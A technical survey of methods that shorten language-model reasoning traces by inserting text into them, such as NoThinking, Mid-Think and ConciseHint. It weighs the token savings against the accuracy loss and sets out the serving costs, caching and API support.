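# Shortening the reasoning of language models by inserting guidance while they think, and what it costs in accuracy

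## Reasoning traces and the points where text can be inserted

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are well-known early examples. The written reasoning, called the reasoning trace, can run to thousands of tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one). Users pay for those tokens and wait for them, but many add little to the answer. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to shorten the trace while the model is still writing it. They use insertion, which means placing text or embeddings that the model did not generate into the trace and having the model continue from the changed text. The difficulty is that insertion can reduce accuracy. The accuracy loss is the drop in percentage points from the unmodified model's accuracy on the same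 questions and settings. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run.

### How a model generates a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it takes in the question and all of the trace up to that point, and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | question, trace so far)

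The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the trace and runs the model again. If an operator adds a sentence to the trace, the model conditions every later token on it, just as if it had written the sentence itself, but the sentence may still have no effect. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) models the loop as a machine reading and writing tapes, and in that model later computation may ignore what the trace contains.

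*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 50 questions, the researchers sampled 100 responses per model with an inserted piece of reasoning and 100 without, and counted how often an expected element still appeared. They found that the inserted reasoning changed the models' outputs.

Most open reasoning models separate the trace from the answer with a pair of markers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) writes the output as a start-of-thinking marker, the trace, an end-of-thinking marker and then the answer. The invented example below uses a word problem about a robe that needs 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white. The bold labels show where an operator could insert text.

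> *(start-of-thinking marker)* **(opening)** Okay, blue takes 2 bolts. White takes half of that, so 1 bolt. **(middle)** Wait, half of what? Half of the blue, so 1 is right. That makes 2 + 1 = 3. Let me add it up again: 2 and 1 give 3. **(end)** *(end-of-thinking marker)* The robe takes 3 bolts.

At the opening, the model has not generated anything yet, so the trace starts with the operator's words. The middle is any point after that, and an operator can insert text there once or many times. *ConciseHint* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly inserts a hint, which is a request for brevity such as "make answer concise!". Other methods insert a statement of how many tokens remain. At the end, the operator can use a forced close, which means inserting the end-of-thinking marker before the model generates it, with or without a sentence in front of it. In the robe example, a forced close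 just before "Let me add it up again" would lose nothing. A forced close before "Wait" would save more tokens, but the model would then have to do the addition in its answer.

Guidance inserted in the middle of a reasoning trace can go before text the model has already written. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the model has already written its first sentences when the hint is inserted right after the first word, "Okay,". The rest of those sentences stays unchanged, so the hint can affect only the tokens generated after it is inserted.

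### Why traces are long and what the length costs

Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model restates the question in a trace, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops paths that fail. All of this can be useful, and on a hard problem the third attempt may be the one that works. But models also do this on easy problems. Tang and colleagues point to repeated self-checking, overlong reasoning on simple questions, and the many tokens that only connect the text ("Okay, so now let me think about...").

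In their measurements, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, used an average of 2,382 tokens for a grade-school word problem, 8,508 for a graduate-level science question and 11,725 for a problem from a selective high-school competition. These counts include the question and the final answer, which are usually a small part of the total. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, used only 981 tokens for the same grade-school problems.

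Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured about 23.5 milliseconds per generated token for Qwen3-8B under a steady load of 16 requests per second. At that speed, the average grade-school problem takes just under a minute and the average competition problem about four and a half minutes. These times are rough estimates, since Verma's test outputs were only 128 tokens long. Long traces also fill memory. On one H100, a widely used data-center chip, Verma found room for 245,088 tokens of working state with Qwen3-14B, enough for 119 simultaneous requests of 2,048 tokens but only 29 of 8,192.

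Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The trace counts as output, so a 10,000-token trace costs 40 cents before the answer begins. For people who run their own hardware, the cost per token depends mostly on how fully they use it. Verma's estimates for Qwen3-8B, at $4 per chip-hour, range from $7.96 per million output tokens with one request at a time to $0.063 with the chip fully loaded. Halving the trace can therefore save a lot of money or almost none, but it shortens the user's wait either way.

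### Decoding and prefilling

Decoding means generating tokens one at a time, which is slow because the model must finish each token before starting the next. Prefilling means reading existing text, and the model can process all of its tokens in parallel. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) describes every request as one prefilling pass over the input followed by a series of decoding steps.

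In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B took about 72 milliseconds to read a 512-token input and produce its first token. That is 0.14 milliseconds per token, against 23.5 for decoding, which makes prefilling nearly 170 times faster. The difference in throughput can be much smaller, because a busy server decodes for many users in the same pass. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens per second per node against 22,300 output tokens, for a much larger model on 96 H100s, so prefilling was only a little over twice as fast there. Prefilling therefore adds little waiting time, but it can use a significant share of a fully loaded server's capacity.

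Inserting text causes prefilling because the software stores intermediate results for each token to avoid computing them again. Those results depend on all the tokens before, so text placed in the middle makes the results for everything after it out of date. Tang and colleagues insert hints into the most recently generated chunk of the trace. If the hint is at the head of the chunk, the model has to reprocess the whole chunk. If it is halfway through, the model reprocesses half, and if it is at the tail, the model processes only the hint itself. With a chunk of 128 tokens, even reprocessing the whole chunk takes about as long as generating one more token.

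Interruptions cost more if the software discards its saved results (the cache) each time. Suppose an operator stops a 10,000-token trace every 500 tokens, edits it and sends it back. The 19 resends total 95,000 tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, used only for comparison because that model accepts no insertions, rereading them would cost 76 cents, nearly twice the 40 cents for generating the trace. At Anthropic's rate for cached text, $0.20 per million tokens, it would cost 2 cents. Anyone who builds an insertion method on repeated calls should check that the cache survives between calls.

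### How insertion differs from prompting and retraining

The simplest way to get a shorter trace is to ask for one by adding "Be concise." to the question. The request comes before the trace starts, so it gives the operator no further influence once the trace is under way. Its effect also depends on the model. According to Anthropic's migration guide, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in the company's tests it did not keep Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

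Developers can retrain a model to reason more briefly by fine-tuning it on short worked solutions or by using reinforcement learning with a reward that takes length into account. The retrained model needs no intervention later, but retraining takes data and computing power, and it affects the model's reasoning on every question. Insertion does not change the model's weights, and an operator can make it stronger or weaker from one question to the next, or within a single trace.

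Inserting text into a trace can be combined with prompting or training. Tang and colleagues also train a hint embedding, the vectors that represent the hint inside the model, while keeping the model's weights fixed, and they combine hints with a prompt that asks for brevity. An operator could also insert text into the trace of a retrained model.

### Who can insert text

Inserting text into a reasoning trace requires stopping the model, editing the trace and restarting generation. In practice, this has to be done by whoever runs the model, usually one with open weights. The code that inserts the text has to match the model's format. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, documentation for a program that serves open models, lists the same pair of markers for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, while some variants of DeepSeek-R1 omit the opening marker. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss puts its analysis and its final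 answer in separate labelled channels.

A few hosted services offer partial support for inserting text into the reasoning trace. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents a beta feature that lets customers supply the start of the reasoning. Huawei Cloud, according to its August 2026 documentation, lets customers supply the start of a model's reply. Whether that text reaches the trace depends on how the service assembles the text for a given model.

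As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer even that for their leading models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe an effort setting, which guides how much the model reasons, and a limit on total output.

| Service and model | Effort setting | Ceiling on trace plus answer | What the customer sees of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Several levels; no "none" setting | max_output_tokens | No raw text |
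| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Five levels, default high | max_tokens | A summary on request |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Low, medium or high, default medium | max_output_tokens | A summary on request |

All three companies charge for the full hidden trace. Anthropic used to accept a thinking budget, a target or limit for the number of tokens in the trace, but Fable 5.2 rejects that parameter, as well as requests in which the customer has written the beginning of the reply. Customers also can't insert guidance by editing the returned reasoning, because Anthropic's server rebuilds the original from an encrypted copy and ignores any text put in an emptied thinking block.

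The ceilings stop the output without making the model reason more briefly, so a customer can pay for a trace and get no answer. OpenAI therefore recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. In an extreme case, Verma capped Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens. The trace used up the entire allowance on average, and accuracy was 8.4%.

A requested thinking budget also does not always take effect. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens through a gateway that passes requests on to different providers. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within each ceiling, averaging 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 whatever the ceiling, because the gateway converts the number to an effort level for OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest ceiling in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. These are older models, but recording the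 tokens each call used is still the remedy. Comparisons of effort levels across companies need the same care. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, maps a single effort option to each provider's own levels, which makes the setting uniform but not necessarily the amount of reasoning (UK AISI, *Reasoning*).

### The benchmarks

Researchers mostly test insertion methods on these question sets:

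- GSM8K: grade-school word problems in arithmetic, with 1,319 in the test portion.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- AMC: problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the first round for strong high-school students in the United States.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the harder round that follows. The 2024 edition, AIME24, has 30 problems.
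- OlympiadBench: mathematics and physics problems at olympiad level.
- GPQA-Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields.
- LiveCodeBench: programming problems from contest sites, with new ones added over time so that a model is less likely to have met them in training.

The scores quoted for insertion methods come from small models. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B without any insertion got 95.86% on GSM8K, 64.67% on AIME24 and 56.87% on GPQA-Diamond. The strongest models now score far higher on AIME24 and GPQA-Diamond. Results from models of this size don't show whether a larger model would lose less accuracy from the same insertion or have less redundant text to cut.

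## Setting the length with the first words of the reasoning

Inserting text at the start of the trace takes the least work, because it requires prefilling only a few tokens, without stopping the model or editing a half-written trace. It can shorten the output by a few percent or by more than 90%, depending on the words and the model.

### Closing the trace before it starts

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) fill in the whole reasoning trace in advance. Their method, NoThinking, puts the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." between the markers that open and close the trace, so the model goes straight to its answer. *AdaptThink* (2025) simplifies this to an empty trace. Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off, also use this method. The software turns reasoning off by adding an empty trace to the input.

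Ma and colleagues mainly tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On two collections of formal theorem-proving problems, NoThinking matched full reasoning with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On competition mathematics and programming, it scored lower than full reasoning when the model had one attempt per question, but caught up when the model had many attempts (up to 64 on the smaller sets) and only one had to be correct. Making many attempts works for formal proofs because a computer can check each one, but it doesn't help a user who needs the first answer to be right.

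NoThinking can greatly reduce accuracy when the model gets only one attempt. In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, with 16 samples per question. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, NoThinking cut the output from 7,815 tokens to 1,496 and accuracy from 64.4% to 43.4%. Accuracy fell more on harder problems, dropping by 14 points on high-school competition problems from the MATH collection and by 30 points on AIME24, from 52.7% to 22.7%.

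NoThinking looks much better than ordinary reasoning when tokens are scarce. With about 700 tokens per question on the 2023 AMC problems, Ma and colleagues got 51.3% with NoThinking and 28.9% with ordinary reasoning. But they enforced the limit by cutting off the ordinary reasoning trace and making the model answer immediately, so the result means that a short, complete solution beats a long one interrupted near the start. With around 3,500 tokens and a single attempt, ordinary reasoning was ahead again. LiveCodeBench was an exception even at low budgets, because closing the trace there hardly shortened the output.

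They also sampled several short answers in parallel and chose among them by a vote weighted by the model's confidence. On the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, this scored 55.79%, against 54.1% for one full-length trace, with a ninth of the latency. However, ordinary traces cut off at the same 3,000-token limit and combined by the same kind of vote scored 58.46%, so the gain probably comes from the voting rather than the closed trace.

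Tu and colleagues tried a gentler opening, a bare "...", after which the model sometimes ends its reasoning immediately and sometimes reasons at length. This cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's token count from 10,633 to 7,453 and its accuracy from 48.6% to 44.2%, but barely changed the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Whether the model skipped the reasoning had no clear relation to the difficulty of the question, so an operator can't rely on this opening to reserve reasoning for challenging questions, which *AdaptThink* found to have notable benefits.

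### What switches the reasoning on and off

In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the opening that sets the mode. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it generates a new one. For each of five openings, they averaged the attention from generated tokens to each opening token across all layers of Qwen3-8B. Whenever the opening contained "Okay", the word Qwen3 normally starts a trace with, that word received the most attention. With reasoning off, attention concentrated on the two newlines after the end-of-thinking marker.

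High attention does not prove that a token has any effect, so they also compared accuracy across the openings. They counted how often "wait" appeared in the outputs, as a rough measure of self-checking.

| Opening given to Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | AIME 2022–24 | GPQA | "Wait" count, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trace, then newlines | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 2,082 |
| Ordinary trace beginning "Okay" | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% | 81,367 |
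| "Okay" without the start-of-thinking marker | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% | 80,272 |
| "Okay" after an invented "reason" tag | 94.0% | 72.7% | 56.6% | 81,075 |
| Empty trace, newlines, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% | 33,724 |

The model reasoned at about full strength without its own start marker, as long as the text began with "Okay". This is good evidence that "Okay" switches reasoning on. What switches it off is less certain, because these tests always keep the end-of-thinking marker and the newlines together, so either or both could be responsible. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, traced the off mode to a small set of attention heads that attend to the empty trace, which fits either explanation.

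### Combining the two signals

The last opening in the table gives the model both signals, and the result falls between the two modes. Mid-Think turns this into a fixed format. The operator supplies, in order:

1. the start-of-thinking marker, two newlines and the end-of-thinking marker, which together make an empty trace;
2. two more newlines;
3. an opening tag containing the word "reason";
4. a newline and the word "Okay".

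The model continues from "Okay", writes its reasoning, closes the "reason" tag and answers. The tag doesn't have to say "reason"; Yang and colleagues also used "begin" and "less think". Because the reasoning now comes after the end-of-thinking marker, software that splits the output at that marker will treat the reasoning as part of the answer. The operator has to split at the closing "reason" tag instead.

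Each cell below gives accuracy and average output length in tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Empty trace | Mid-Think | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | 87.2%, 898 | 92.0%, 3,007 | 94.0%, 5,099 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 83.2%, 1,013 | 92.3%, 2,753 | 94.6%, 5,557 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH-500 | 75.6%, 1,047 | 89.4%, 3,333 | 90.6%, 4,031 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 60.8%, 1,045 | 72.6%, 2,062 | 85.6%, 4,345 |
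| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 68.2%, 718 | 74.6%, 1,655 | 86.8%, 3,957 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 40.8%, 760 | 49.7%, 2,212 | 65.9%, 9,931 |
| Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 46.8%, 509 | 62.7%, 2,147 | 72.3%, 8,959 |

For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, Mid-Think removes 40 to 50% of the tokens and lowers accuracy by about 2 points. The two distilled DeepSeek models lose 12 to 13 points. They have no built-in mode for turning reasoning off, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the closing marker and newlines affect the distilled Qwen model more strongly. On programming problems, the method removes more than three quarters of the output and lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16 points. The same format shortens Phi's output by only 17%. "Intermediate" therefore describes where the result falls, and an operator can't predict the actual length without measuring it.

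Mid-Think also scored higher with fewer tokens than two simpler methods in a test of Qwen3-14B on MATH-500. It scored 92.1% with 2,589 tokens, compared with 91.2% and 3,131 tokens for a prompt that asked for a shorter output, and 89.6% and 2,673 tokens for a limit of 2,000 tokens on the trace. Its 0.9-point lead over the prompt is four or five questions out of 500, which could easily be chance, but the reduction of 542 tokens is more convincing.

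### Why the trigger has to match the model

"Okay" works because of the text the models learned from. Yang and colleagues tested this with DASD-4B-Thinking, a model whose traces begin with "We need". In this model, attention shifted from "Okay" to "We". Mid-Think with "We" in place of "Okay" scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 2,796 tokens. This was between the results for the empty trace (82.4%, 2,219 tokens) and the full trace (90.8%, 3,516 tokens). On Qwen3-8B, using "We" gave a score of 82.2% with 1,104 tokens, almost the same as with reasoning off.

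In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a trigger in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or reason. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in one stage of the training data for Olmo-3-7B and retrained the model. When the response opened with "Chicken", accuracy on MATH-500 was 2.4% without the edit and 37.2% with it, about the same as with "Okay". In another version of the data, they also replaced "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. With that version, opening with "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

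An operator has to find which opening words work for each model. The simplest way is to sample some ordinary traces and see how they begin. Some models may have no effective opening, and Wang and colleagues found none for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried.

Further training can also make an empty trace less effective at turning reasoning off. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with the empty trace in place. Its accuracy on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200 and contained ten times as many phrases such as "wait". The researchers conclude that much of the gain came from reactivating reasoning the model already had. In a training run by Yang and colleagues, answers after an empty trace also grew, from 4,520 tokens to 13,591. An opening that shortens a model's reasoning may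 therefore work less well after fine-tuning, so its effect is worth measuring again.

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with the Mid-Think format, which took 46 hours instead of 54. They report a score of 72.4% on AIME with full reasoning, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. The model had scored 71.6% before either, so most of that difference comes from ordinary training lowering the score.

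### Instructions in the trace and in the prompt

An opening can also ask the model to reason less without skipping the reasoning entirely. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) compares this with making the same request in the prompt. The prompt version was "Please solve it without thinking too much." The trace version began with "Okay" and continued in the first person, "I need to solve it without thinking too much." The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and trace length in tokens. R1-Qwen is short for the distilled DeepSeek models, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen.

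| Request for brevity | R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4%, 3,281 | 90.8%, 3,101 | 90.0%, 3,926 |
| In the prompt | 88.8%, 2,836 | 89.4%, 2,718 | 89.8%, 3,454 |
| In the trace | 88.6%, 2,494 | 90.0%, 2,388 | 90.6%, 3,781 |
| In both | 89.4%, 2,043 | 89.6%, 1,891 | 91.6%, 3,151 |

On the two distilled models, the sentence in the trace saved nearly twice as much as the one in the prompt. On QwQ-32B, it saved only 4%, compared with 12% for the prompt. Using both saved the most on all three models, between 20 and 39%. Accuracy was at most 1.4 points below the unmodified model's in every condition, but MATH-500 is fairly easy for these models and the comparison includes no harder set.

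The researchers attribute this advantage to reasoning models attending mostly to their own trace and little to the prompt, but their evidence is attention maps from a safety benchmark, not from the brevity test. The advantage extends to other instructions. When told to obey constraints such as avoiding commas, R1-Qwen-32B complied fully with 70.4% of prompts as written, 75.2% with a reminder in the prompt and 77.1% with the reminder in the trace instead. Changing "I" to "you" in the inserted sentence made little difference in their safety tests.

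### How early the words have to come

Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of one of the first six paragraphs of Olmo-3-7B's responses, testing each position separately. Inserting it in the first or second paragraph raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 38% to between 69 and 71%, while inserting it in a later one lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30%. The difference may be due to how long the word affected the model's internal state. At every position, "Okay" made that state more similar to the states produced by reasoning traces in the training data, but the change lasted through the next 128 tokens only when the word was in the first or second paragraph.

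This was a base model, and the word was meant to start reasoning, not to shorten it. A similar opening lengthened its responses from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the experiment doesn't show whether a late request for brevity works. However, the safety tests in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* had similar results. A reminder to be responsible had more effect on R1-Qwen-32B when inserted at the opening than in the middle or near the end of the trace. The researchers suspect that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run.

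### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A model whose reasoning trace is left empty often reasons in its answer instead. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Another model, which agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time, judged whether the text before each final answer contained a step of inference. It found such a step in 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions and 99.7% of responses to open-ended mathematics problems.

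Adding the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" reduced that to 62%. It also lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average across the five models whose reasoning can be turned off completely. On multiple-choice questions, the same instruction cut the share of responses with visible reasoning from 46% to 5%, and accuracy changed much less.

Lei and colleagues then left no room for reasoning by starting the model's answer with "The answer is" and an open answer box. Average accuracy for four models on the open-ended problems fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. They scored only the first box, so a model that corrected itself afterwards got no credit. Even so, the drop suggests that much of the accuracy a model keeps under NoThinking comes from working through the problem in its answer.

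Because reasoning can move from the trace into the answer, anyone measuring the saving has to count the tokens of the whole output. The amount that moves varies between models. On LiveCodeBench, Ma and colleagues saved few tokens by closing the trace of their 32-billion-parameter model, whereas Qwen3-8B used 760 tokens instead of 9,931 and scored 25 points lower.

### When to use an opening

Writing the first words of the reasoning suits an operator who wants to edit each request once, without running a loop that intervenes as the model generates. It also works on the few hosted services that let customers write the start of the reasoning, but a format like Mid-Think, which closes the trace and opens another tag, also requires control over the markers.

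The safest first choice is to open the reasoning with a sentence asking for less thinking and to make the same request in the prompt. This works without knowing the model's trigger word, as long as the sentence begins naturally, and it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 only slightly. Mid-Think shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models more on problems of that difficulty. On AIME, almost the same opening lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16 points, so it is a poor choice for hard problems unless speed matters more than accuracy. An empty trace suits questions with a few fixed answers, or those where a program can check several attempts.

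All of these openings offer only a few settings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Mid-Think can't produce an arbitrary budget, such as 10% or 70% of the full trace. An operator can ask for a particular length by writing a number of tokens into the opening. The operator also has to choose the opening before seeing how hard the model finds the question, and can strengthen or relax it later only by inserting more text during the trace.

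## Repeating a request for brevity as the model reasons

ConciseHint, the method of Tang and colleagues, inserts its hint often at first and less often as the trace grows. It uses the length of the trace so far to estimate the question's difficulty, so the operator doesn't have to judge it in advance.

### The algorithm

The hint, "make answer concise!", goes between the two markers that open and close a message in Qwen's chat format, with a hyphen on either side. For each question, the operator's program runs a loop:

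1. Set the length so far to 0 and the insertion interval to 128 tokens.
2. Send the model the question and the trace so far, and let it generate one interval's worth of new tokens. This new text is the chunk.
3. Compute the insertion position and insert the hint there, inside the chunk.
4. Append the changed chunk to the trace and add the chunk's tokens to the length so far.
5. Stop if the model has finished its output. Otherwise compute the next interval and go back to step 2.

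Two formulas control the loop:

interval = 128 + 0.2 × length

position = interval × min((interval − 128) / 1024, 0.8)

"Length" (l in the paper) is the number of tokens the model has generated so far, excluding the hints. "Interval" (τ) is the number of tokens in the next chunk, and "position" is how many of those tokens come before the hint. The "min" takes the smaller of its two values, which keeps the hint within the first 80% of the chunk. The number 1024 sets how quickly the hint moves from the start of the chunk towards the end. The paper uses α for 128 and β for 0.2. Tang and colleagues kept α and β the same for all models and benchmarks in their main experiments, to avoid tuning them for each one.

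The position formula balances accuracy against rereading. Early in the trace, when a hint came near the tail of a chunk, the model tended either to finish soon afterwards or to repeat what it had written since the previous hint, and accuracy fell. A hint at the head avoids this but causes the most rereading, so Tang and colleagues place the hint at the head at first and move it towards the tail as the chunks get longer.

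### The schedule in numbers

A chunk adds its own length to the trace, so the next interval is longer by 0.2 times that amount. Each interval is therefore 1.2 times the one before: 128, 154, 184, 221 and so on. Adding them up gives the length after k chunks:

length after k chunks = 640 × (1.2^k − 1)

The table follows the schedule through a long trace, with values rounded to whole tokens.

| Chunk | Length before the chunk | Interval | Position of the hint | Tokens between the hint and the chunk's end |
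|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| 2 | 128 | 154 | 4 | 150 |
| 3 | 282 | 184 | 10 | 174 |
| 4 | 466 | 221 | 20 | 201 |
| 5 | 687 | 265 | 36 | 230 |
| 8 | 1,653 | 459 | 148 | 311 |
| 10 | 2,662 | 660 | 343 | 317 |
| 12 | 4,115 | 951 | 761 | 190 |
| 15 | 7,577 | 1,643 | 1,315 | 329 |

A 1,200-token trace ends during its sixth chunk, so it gets five hints that can affect later text. A 10,500-token trace ends during its sixteenth chunk and gets 15. With a fixed interval of 64 tokens, the longer trace would get about 164. Once a trace is a few thousand tokens long, doubling its length adds only about four hints.

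The interval minus 128 is 0.2 times the length, so the fraction in the formula equals the length divided by 5,120. The position therefore reaches its 80% cap at 4,096 tokens, and the twelfth chunk is the first to start after that point.

The hint moves towards the tail in percentage terms, but the last column of the table shows that at least 128 tokens always separate it from the next token the model generates. For most of a long trace, the gap is between 150 and 330 tokens. A fixed gap of about 200 tokens would be a simpler rule and produce much the same positions, though Tang and colleagues didn't test one.

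Hints become less frequent as the reasoning gets longer. The model gets about eight hints per thousand tokens at the start, but after 10,000 tokens the interval is 2,128 tokens, which is less than one hint per two thousand tokens. The paper's explanation of the schedule describes this correctly, but after the interval formula, Tang and colleagues write that the hint intensity will increase with the length of the reasoning, which could confuse anyone implementing the method.

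### Trace length as a sign of difficulty

The growing interval depends on two assumptions: that a trace still running is probably about a hard problem, and that the reasoning on a hard problem contains less that the model could leave out. Tang and colleagues call the first a prior and the second intuitive. (Their sentence on the second says that redundancy rises with complexity, but their argument needs it to fall.)

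The first assumption holds on average, as Qwen3-8B's outputs are about five times as long on AIME24 as on GSM8K. But it can fail on a single question. Suppose the model solves the robe problem within 200 tokens and then keeps checking the sum. By the eighth chunk, the interval between hints has grown to 459 tokens, so hints become rarer when the model is only repeating itself and they could help most.

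Trace length also depends on the model. On GSM8K, a trace as long as DeepSeek-R1-14B's average output would get five hints, or one every 200 tokens. A trace as long as Qwen3-8B's average output, which is more than twice the length, would get eight, or one every 300 tokens. Qwen3-8B would therefore get less frequent reminders even though it has more to cut.

The schedule can also fail in the opposite way, on a hard problem with a short solution. Every question gets the same five hints in its first 950 tokens, because the schedule has no information about difficulty until the trace is long. If a hard problem needs only 700 tokens, including one essential check, the model does all of that reasoning while the hints are most frequent. The hints can also make trace length a misleading measure of difficulty. If they lead the model to make a brief, careless attempt at a hard problem, the short trace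 looks like the trace of an easy one, and the hints never become less frequent.

The evidence points partly against the second assumption. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that on hard problems, Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open model, produced 7,506 of an average 12,643 thinking tokens (59%) after its answer had settled. *DyCon* (2026) similarly reports that, for every model tested, the correct answer typically first appears in the first third to first half of the reasoning trace.

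If so, most of the removable text is in the second half, where ConciseHint inserts the fewest hints. In a 10,500-token trace, 12 of the 15 hints come in the first half. The early hints stay in the trace, so the model can still attend to them later, but no one has shown how long their effect lasts.

However, some late reasoning is useful. *Concise-9B* retrained Qwen3.5-9B to reason more briefly, then checked what the original model would have answered at the lengths where the retrained one stopped. On the hard set, the original model was right on 866 problems at those lengths, compared with 934 when it ran to its own end. Some questions are still open late in the trace, and nobody can tell which ones from its length. The growing interval is therefore a reasonable precaution against spoiling those answers, though a poor estimate of how much the model could cut.

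### Turning the pseudocode into a program

Tang and colleagues give the method as 13 lines of pseudocode. Anyone who copies it literally will run into several problems:

- **A missing token.** The formula that joins the chunk back together ends at interval − 1. In Python, that range leaves out the last token, so each chunk would lose one. The second part should run to the end of the chunk.
- **The first hint.** A position of 0 puts the first hint before the model's first token. If the model generates its own start-of-thinking marker, the hint lands in front of the marker, outside the trace. In the paper's worked example the hint comes after "Okay,", which also leaves in place the word that switches on Qwen3's reasoning.
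- **Hints in the answer.** The loop runs until the model finishes its whole output, with no check for the end-of-thinking marker. It also inserts a hint into the final chunk before testing whether the model has stopped. The program should stop inserting once the trace closes and remove any hints from text that users will see.
- **No overall limit.** The only token limit applies to a single chunk. A model that gets stuck repeating itself would keep going until it fills its context, so the operator has to add a ceiling.

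The formula also sets the hint's position without regard to the surrounding text. Since a token can be part of a word or number, a hint can split an equation or a multi-digit number. Moving the hint to the nearest sentence break would prevent this with almost no extra work, but it would change the method that Tang and colleagues tested.

The markers around the hint also need checking on other models. They have a special meaning in Qwen's format, but a model with a different format may process them as ordinary punctuation, which would make the hint a slightly different input.

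### What the server has to support

The loop needs a raw text completion interface, which continues exactly the text it receives. A chat interface rearranges messages into the model's format and may remove earlier reasoning. *Context Language Models* (2026) mentions this removal as a source of extra prefilling. ConciseHint-T, the version with trained hint embeddings, also needs a server that accepts vectors in place of text.

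Each chunk is a separate call. A 1,200-token trace takes six calls. A 10,500-token trace takes 16, compared with 165 at a fixed interval of 64 tokens. On a busy server, each call may have to queue again. An operator who controls the serving program can avoid the repeated queueing by running the loop inside that program.

Most of the remaining overhead depends on cache reuse. If the server keeps its saved results between calls, the model reprocesses only the text after each hint, which comes to about 3,700 tokens over the 15 insertions in the 10,500-token trace. At the speeds Verma measured for Qwen3-8B, this takes about half a second, while generating the trace takes about four minutes. If every hint were inserted at the head, the model would have to reprocess 9,220 tokens, which would take 1.3 seconds. Moving the hint towards the tail therefore saves less than a second per trace, which hardly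 matters to a single user but frees some capacity on a fully loaded server.

Without the cache, the model reprocesses the whole trace after every chunk, about 45,700 tokens in total. With a fixed interval of 64 instead of the growing one, the total would be about 866,000.

Three details of the cache affect these figures. First, the serving program vLLM saves results in blocks of 16 tokens and, as *Fairway* (2026) explains, stops reusing them at the first block that differs. A hint in the middle of a block makes the model reread that block from its start, which adds up to 15 tokens per insertion. Second, the server discards some saved blocks when memory is full. If it discards a trace's blocks between two calls, the model has to reread the trace from the beginning. Third, the outdated results for the text after each hint stay in memory until the server needs the space, as *Callo* (2026) describes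 for edited prompts in general.

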